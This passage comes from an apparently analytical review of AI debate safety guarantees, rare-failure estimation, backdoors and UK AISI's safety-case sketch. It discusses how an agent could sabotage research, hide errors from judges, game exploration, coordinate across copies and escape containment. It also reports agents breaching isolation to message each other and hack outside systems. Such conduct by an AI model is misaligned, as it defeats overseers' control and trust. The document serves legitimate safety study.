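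Importance sampling goes wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can make an estimate collapse. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes mixing the model under test with an unsafe one and extrapolating back. A reply to the post gives an example in which the unsafe model insults people with the word "numbskull", while the model under test would say "buffoon". Mixing in the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation misses "buffoon".

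Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a second one, and spend more of the budget on partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) instead uses no samples, and calculates approximately how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network. This method's advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer, but so far it works only for networks with random, untrained weights.

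### Forecasting the worst question

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability, p, for each test question and extrapolate from the ten highest values. The method assumes that −log p for the worst question falls as a power of the number of questions.

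For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a p of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Multiplying the number of questions by ten halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst question in 10,000 has a p of 1%, and the worst in 100,000 has a p of 10%.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, 34% of the forecasts were too low. They assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and leave changes in distribution to later work.

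Even when all questions come from a single distribution, the test may contain no example of a rare and dangerous kind. The extrapolation is then based only on the other kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this makes the forecast too low. They also tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for every model. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word.

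Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But it requires risk scores for a set of questions as large as the deployment it simulates, and a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

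### When nobody notices the wrong verdict

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure, which in the experiments was a particular token, a keyword or another model's judgment. A wrong debate verdict has no such marker on the questions where debate is most needed. The methods can't supply the missing answers, though they could make a test with known answers more informative.

A detector that misses most errors can still be useful. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer on one question in 10,000, and a panel of experts would notice one in 100 of these errors. The panel would then object to a wrong verdict on one question in a million, a rate that a good estimator might distinguish from zero. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about detecting catastrophic actions, but warns that if the detector has no chance of recognising some of them, a deceptive system that knows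 this can appear harmless. And if the panel also wrongly objects to one correct verdict in 1,000, its false alarms will outnumber the errors it catches by about 1,000 to 1.

A developer could instead estimate how often two debates on the same question end in different verdicts. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it misses questions that the system gets wrong every time.

Backdoors are even harder to handle. Importance sampling would estimate zero for a signature-based backdoor, because no efficient search can find an input that triggers it. For the networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, no efficient estimator could reliably give different figures for the clean and backdoored versions, since comparing the figures would reveal the backdoor.

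### Restoring a bound

The simplest remedy is to use the system only on the distribution that the developer tested, which suits a fixed batch of work. Suppose a company wants to check 100,000 software functions for security flaws. The system gives a verdict on all of them, and experts then check a random sample. Because the sample is chosen after the verdicts, the system can't behave differently on the functions in it. If 300 checks find no errors, the 3/n calculation gives a bound of 1% on the error rate for the whole batch. The bound no longer applies if the company then acts only on the most surprising verdicts, and the method doesn't work for an assistant whose users can ask anything.

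A developer can also have the system decline unfamiliar questions. If a filter removes every question that is more than κ times as likely in use as in the test, wrong verdicts make up at most κε of all the questions users ask. If the questions it should have removed but didn't make up a share β of all user questions, the bound becomes κε + β. Such a filter is hard to build because nobody can calculate the probability of a real user's question exactly. It also doesn't catch a signal that looks ordinary. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is a random draw from the tested distribution, so a filter that looks only at the question has no basis for rejecting it.

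Changing the question slightly might remove a signal without anyone having to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input neutralises any backdoor that depends on small enough changes to the input. The averaged model stays accurate if the right answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can defeat this with a larger change. In a debate, rewording each question might destroy a code hidden in its exact wording, but a signal that is part of the question's meaning, such as a news event, would survive.

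The third remedy is to keep sampling real questions while the system is in use and have experts check the verdicts. Each new sample gives a bound for the questions people are asking now, even if these differ from the questions in the original test. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts in the same way, which would make them less vulnerable to a change in distribution. But the experts must be able to recognise a wrong verdict, and they may find it only after someone has acted on it. If a rare signal appears in one question in a million, an audit of 1% of the questions has a 99% chance of missing it, so auditing is mainly useful in low-stakes settings.

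## What a safety argument needs from debate

A soundness theorem is only one part of an argument that a system is safe to use. A developer also has to show that its assumptions hold for a particular trained model, and that the errors the theorem allows would do little harm.

The whole argument usually takes the form of a safety case. UK AISI uses the term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A model can therefore have a convincing safety case for one job but not for another. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

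UK AISI's sketch (Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025) outlines a safety argument that a future developer could make. It was the first such sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its main evidence. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the method as a way to split a broad safety claim into problems that researchers can work on in parallel, some with proofs and some with experiments.

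*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of the safety-critical industries they borrow from. Those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished system. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it prescribes how to train the model, where to run it and how to keep correcting it.

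### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The sketch covers a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy advises researchers but can't run code. The sketch doesn't cover questions that involve value judgments.

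The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The argument that it won't has four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to optimal play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

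### Claim 1: the model has learned to debate well

The first claim needs a convergence guarantee, such as an upper limit on exploitability. UK AISI divides this guarantee into three requirements: near-optimal debaters must exist within realistic computing limits, training must converge, and it must converge near the best strategies overall.

A proof can support the first part, although the published theorem for prover-estimator debate allows Bob to be impractically large. Developers can check the second part by watching for diminishing returns from further training. The third part has little support. Efficient algorithms can solve games in which one player commits to a strategy first, but only when the game is small enough to list every strategy in a table, and debate is far too large for that. Training might also be slow because a model's learned intuitions can require enormous trees of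 explicit argument.

UK AISI thinks the main threat is exploration hacking, where a debater deliberately avoids trying certain strategies. Its sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. UK AISI calls its ranking of threats mostly a hunch and leaves the space for evidence blank.

Nobody knows how to establish that a debater isn't missing out on reward it could find by exploring further. One idea is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to draw many replies from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to get. UK AISI is optimistic because this problem is better defined than detecting a scheming model. Developers only have to establish whether the debater could get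 more reward, not work out its goals.

### Claim 2: good play means mostly correct answers

An exploration guarantee makes things worse if the judge rewards wrong answers. The second claim is that the judge mostly doesn't reward them, and supporting this claim requires both a theorem with a positive margin and evidence about human judgment.

Most of the answers have no labels to check them against, so UK AISI compares debate with M, the very large computation that debate is meant to speed up. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances.

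The first half is the job of protocols such as prover-estimator debate. No theorem about debate covers the second half, and UK AISI lists several ways it could fail:

- Some truths have no convincing step-by-step argument. A good researcher's sense of which project is promising may be one of them.
- Alice can change the meaning of a word between subclaims. Suppose she argues that a "reliable" monitor will stop sabotage. One subclaim is true if "reliable" means that the monitor catches nearly all sabotage, and another is true if it means that the monitor gives the same result each time. A judge who sees only one of them finds nothing wrong. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.
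- People may make systematic errors, and nobody knows what level of error is low enough.
- The model that stands in for human judges may misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

The argument also needs M to be stable. The sketch offers no evidence for this, but suggests that instability would make the system less useful rather than less safe, since the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. The published theorem only partly supports this suggestion, because a developer who sees a low average payoff for Alice can tell that some questions lack stable arguments, but not which ones.

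The theorem guarantees even a modest error rate only under strict conditions. With the margin of 1/729 from the drug-trial example, an error rate of 0.1% requires training to bring both debaters within about 0.0000003 of their best payoffs, and at most one question in 3.6 million can lack a stable argument.

### Claim 3: continued training keeps the error rate low

During use, people may ask new kinds of questions, and the model may behave differently once it believes training is over. UK AISI's solution is to keep training. Every answer and action during use also goes to debate, and the developer regularly updates the model with the same reward as before.

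This helps only if the model can't do much damage between updates. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation isn't low-stakes if AI systems could quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, because a correction would come too late.

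Christiano formally defines a low-stakes setting using two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the total value of the outcome if an aligned system, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can respond to a given decision. A system can therefore do up to about ρk of damage before retraining corrects it, and the setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

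With these definitions, we can add up the harm from many decisions. We start with a history in which an aligned system makes all T decisions, then replace them one at a time, in order, with the decisions the real system made. Each replacement adds at most ρ harm, and adds none if the real decision was as good as the aligned one. After T replacements we have the real history, so the total harm is the sum of the harm added at each step. A bound on the average harm per decision therefore also gives a bound on total harm.

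With a perfect reward, Christiano aims for a total loss on the order of ρk√T. This grows more slowly than the number of decisions, because the system adapts after each change in the questions. A debate reward is imperfect, and retraining can't remove errors that the judge approves. UK AISI therefore adds a second term:

total loss = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one hour of a researcher's time, corrections take 100 decisions, and ε′ is 0.1%. Ignoring constant factors, adaptation can waste 100,000 hours over the first million decisions, or six minutes per decision. Over 100 million decisions it can waste a million hours, or 36 seconds per decision. The errors that debate misses waste at most another 3.6 seconds per decision, however long training continues.

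The √T bound is proven only for convex problems, where gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar bound in practice because weaknesses in training hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. Christiano acknowledges that this argument is a heuristic.

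Low stakes for each decision also don't guarantee overall safety. In Christiano's hypothetical example, safeguards make every large change slow, but AI systems could still cause great harm through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Retraining prevents this only if the reward identifies the harmful steps, so the third claim depends on the second.

### Claim 4: the setting tolerates some errors

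UK AISI pessimistically assumes that the model makes each remaining error where it does the most harm. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The sketch lists three such outcomes (sabotaged research, malicious code in the agent's output, and the agent's escape) but works through only the first.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage requires 100 errors. The expected number of errors is 10. By Markov's inequality, the probability of 100 or more is at most 10/100, or 10%, even if the agent coordinates its errors perfectly. An agent can reach this limit by making exactly 100 errors in one run out of ten and none in the others.

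If the errors were independent, the probability would be less than 10<sup>−62</sup>. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because one cause, such as a misunderstood piece of software, can produce several errors. In the following figures, the expected number of errors is still 10, and separate causes are assumed to arise independently.

| Errors from each cause | Probability of at least 100 errors |
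|---|---|
| 1 | below 10<sup>−62</sup> |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 50 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| Any pattern (Markov's inequality) | at most 10% |

A single model makes independent errors only if its tasks are independent draws and nothing connects one action to the next. The agent's actions don't meet these conditions, because they belong to one project and the agent remembers what it did earlier. Separate copies of the model have the same weights, so they share misconceptions, and they can all react to a common signal such as a date or a news event.

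Errors can also be correlated because they come from the same training run. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model with an error rate of 1%, and the rest produce one that never errs. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the probability of at least 100 errors in 10,000 uses is about 5%. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the finished model, provided it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

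UK AISI resets the datacentre after each run so the agent can't continue a plan from one run to the next. But it notes that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies might coordinate without contact because they are the same underlying system. For example, each copy could separately decide to falsify only results about monitoring.

Physical separation can fail too. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that should have been isolated left messages for each other by writing files to a service for software packages, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). They also used the service to reach the internet, and they broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

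The risk adds up over repeated runs. Two runs a day make 730 a year, so if each has a 10% chance of at least 100 errors, an average of 73 runs a year will have that many. To keep the probability of any such run below 1% for the year, whatever the pattern of errors, the error rate must be below about one in seven million.

As a further check, the sketch has a version of the model trained as a checker debate each of the agent's papers n times, and the developers use a paper only if it passes all n debates. Repetition doesn't help catch an error that every debate would miss. Z could also fall during use, as continued training makes the model more capable. And the agent could mislead researchers over a long period with statements that are technically true, which wouldn't count as errors.

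### When one error is enough

If the agent copies itself out of the datacentre, the developer can't retrain the copy, so one success may be enough to cause harm (Z = 1). With 10,000 actions and independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one error is 99.995%. Grouping errors together makes harm less likely here, so a model that needs only one success does better by spreading its attempts across many runs.

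To keep the probability of any error below 1% without assuming that errors are independent, the error rate must be at most one in a million. Showing this would take an error-free test of three million questions. Claim 3 also fails, because the developer can't let the model make a mistake and then correct it.

UK AISI says its sketch does not work for such uses and offers two ideas for extending it, though it is far from confident in either. The first is to debate and train on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. A bad candidate then does no harm unless the agent selects it, and generating many candidates could reduce the risk further. UK AISI says this might repair claim 3, though not all of claim 4.

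The second idea is to search for contexts where the model would behave badly. Developers may need such a method for the exploration guarantee anyway, and could also use it to make training resemble real use more closely. UK AISI adds that human judges might be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones, which would leave only harmless errors. This is plausible for honest mistakes, but a model that chooses its errors would select the severe ones that judges miss.

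### What each guarantee could support

The sketch combines several guarantees because none covers all four claims. The table compares the main candidates, including some that the sketch doesn't use.

| Guarantee | Proved result | Main assumptions | Can a developer check them? | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Limited chance of error on every question, against any opponent | People could settle the question step by step; Bob can predict their judgments; the judgments are right | Partly: surveys test Bob's predictions but not errors that people share | Long tasks that people could check, including high-stakes ones if their judgments are reliable |
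| Li and colleagues' protocol | Each debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, where ρ is the stability limit | The rule for combining subclaims is right; so are the human judgments | Partly: the protocol checks stability but not the rule or the judgments | Single questions with a stable argument, after enough repetitions |
| Prover-estimator debate | More than a fraction 1 − 5ε of answers are correct | Training ends very close to equilibrium; almost every question has a stable argument that Alice can evaluate | Hardly: a low payoff shows a problem, but a high one may mean that Bob is weak | Low-stakes settings |
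| Exploitability bound | At most a fraction δ/γ of answers are wrong | Exploitability is at most δ; the margin is at least γ | Only in one direction: a search can show that δ is too low, never that it is high enough | Low-stakes settings |
| Error-free test of n questions | Error rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence | The labels are right; users ask questions from the tested distribution | Yes for a fixed batch that experts can judge | Fixed batches and low-stakes settings |
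| Models that prove their answers | The verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, on every question | A sound verifier exists for the task | Yes, by proof | High-stakes questions in the few areas with such a verifier |
| Continued training | Total loss grows as ρk√T + ρε′T | Training behaves as it would on a convex problem; the reward is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of cases; no decision costs more than ρ | Threat modelling can estimate ρ; ε′ has to come from another guarantee | Low-stakes settings |

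The guarantees for the first two protocols hold for each question, so they could in principle support a decision where one error is serious. Their weak point is their reliance on human judgment. The average bounds for trained debaters share this weakness and also need evidence about how training ended.

### Is a small average error enough?

UK AISI wants an average bound mainly because the first very advanced systems could do essential alignment research under careful conditions, where a few errors might be tolerable. The results could help developers make later systems safe for high-stakes uses. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes a similar plan and is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. A large amount of such research could then help automate more conceptual research. Experiments and proofs can also reveal errors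 that debate missed.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this doesn't cover the work that matters most. Some necessary tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Examples are assessing whether a new system is safe overall and deciding which research directions deserve resources. The paper predicts that AI-generated research on such tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Some could be "alien mistakes", which are unlike the ones people make and so are harder for reviewers to find.

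This is an objection to calling research low-stakes. Suppose 100 papers share an error, and a company relies on them when it decides to release a much more capable model. Each paper alone did little harm, but the release is a single decision that may be irreversible. So the stakes depend on how people use the research, as well as on what the agent can do from inside the datacentre.

The case for a worst-case guarantee is strongest against a model that chooses when to fail. Such a model can stay within any average limit by saving its errors for the occasions that matter most. If it sabotages the most important 0.1% of its work, it has the same average error rate as a model that makes random slips 0.1% of the time. A commenter on Christiano's post considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved in practice, and adds that risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world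 abruptly and irreversibly. If so, an average bound leaves out the most serious danger.

UK AISI replies that its argument already allows for a malicious model, since it treats every remaining error as the worst possible one. That reply is sound if Z is large and the datacentre does contain the agent. Buhl, answering a critic, agreed that this is the sketch's weakest part. The agent might persuade people to relax the rules, or interfere with the continued training. Buhl still expects a period in which other controls can handle these problems well enough and debate is important for catching subtler sabotage. Buhl was also unsure whether debaters would converge to honesty rather than subtle manipulation.

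Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts safety cases more generally. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases would then rest on unprincipled judgments, and pressure to continue AI development would turn them into a stamp of approval.

UK AISI also says that its own argument is not strong with current techniques. This is compatible with Westover's position, because UK AISI uses the unfinished argument to find research problems, while Westover objects to letting companies proceed on the basis of such arguments. An average bound that depends on unchecked assumptions is useful for finding research problems but would be a poor reason to let a company proceed.

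### What AI companies rely on

According to UK AISI, by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. OpenAI published early guidelines in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

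OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring, as Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, the training team must respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. This process resembles a debate between people with executives as judges, but Bu's account includes no debate between AI systems and no proven limit on errors.

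In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 lists four layers, none of which is debate: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with human response. OpenAI says it depends mainly on containment and monitoring during the research stage because developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

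The main figures in that account are reaction times rather than error rates. Reaction times still matter to a low-stakes argument because they limit what a system can do before someone stops it. On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in its containment. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

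OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each took an action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would be expected to make 35 errors in 35 seconds and 9,000 in two and a half hours.
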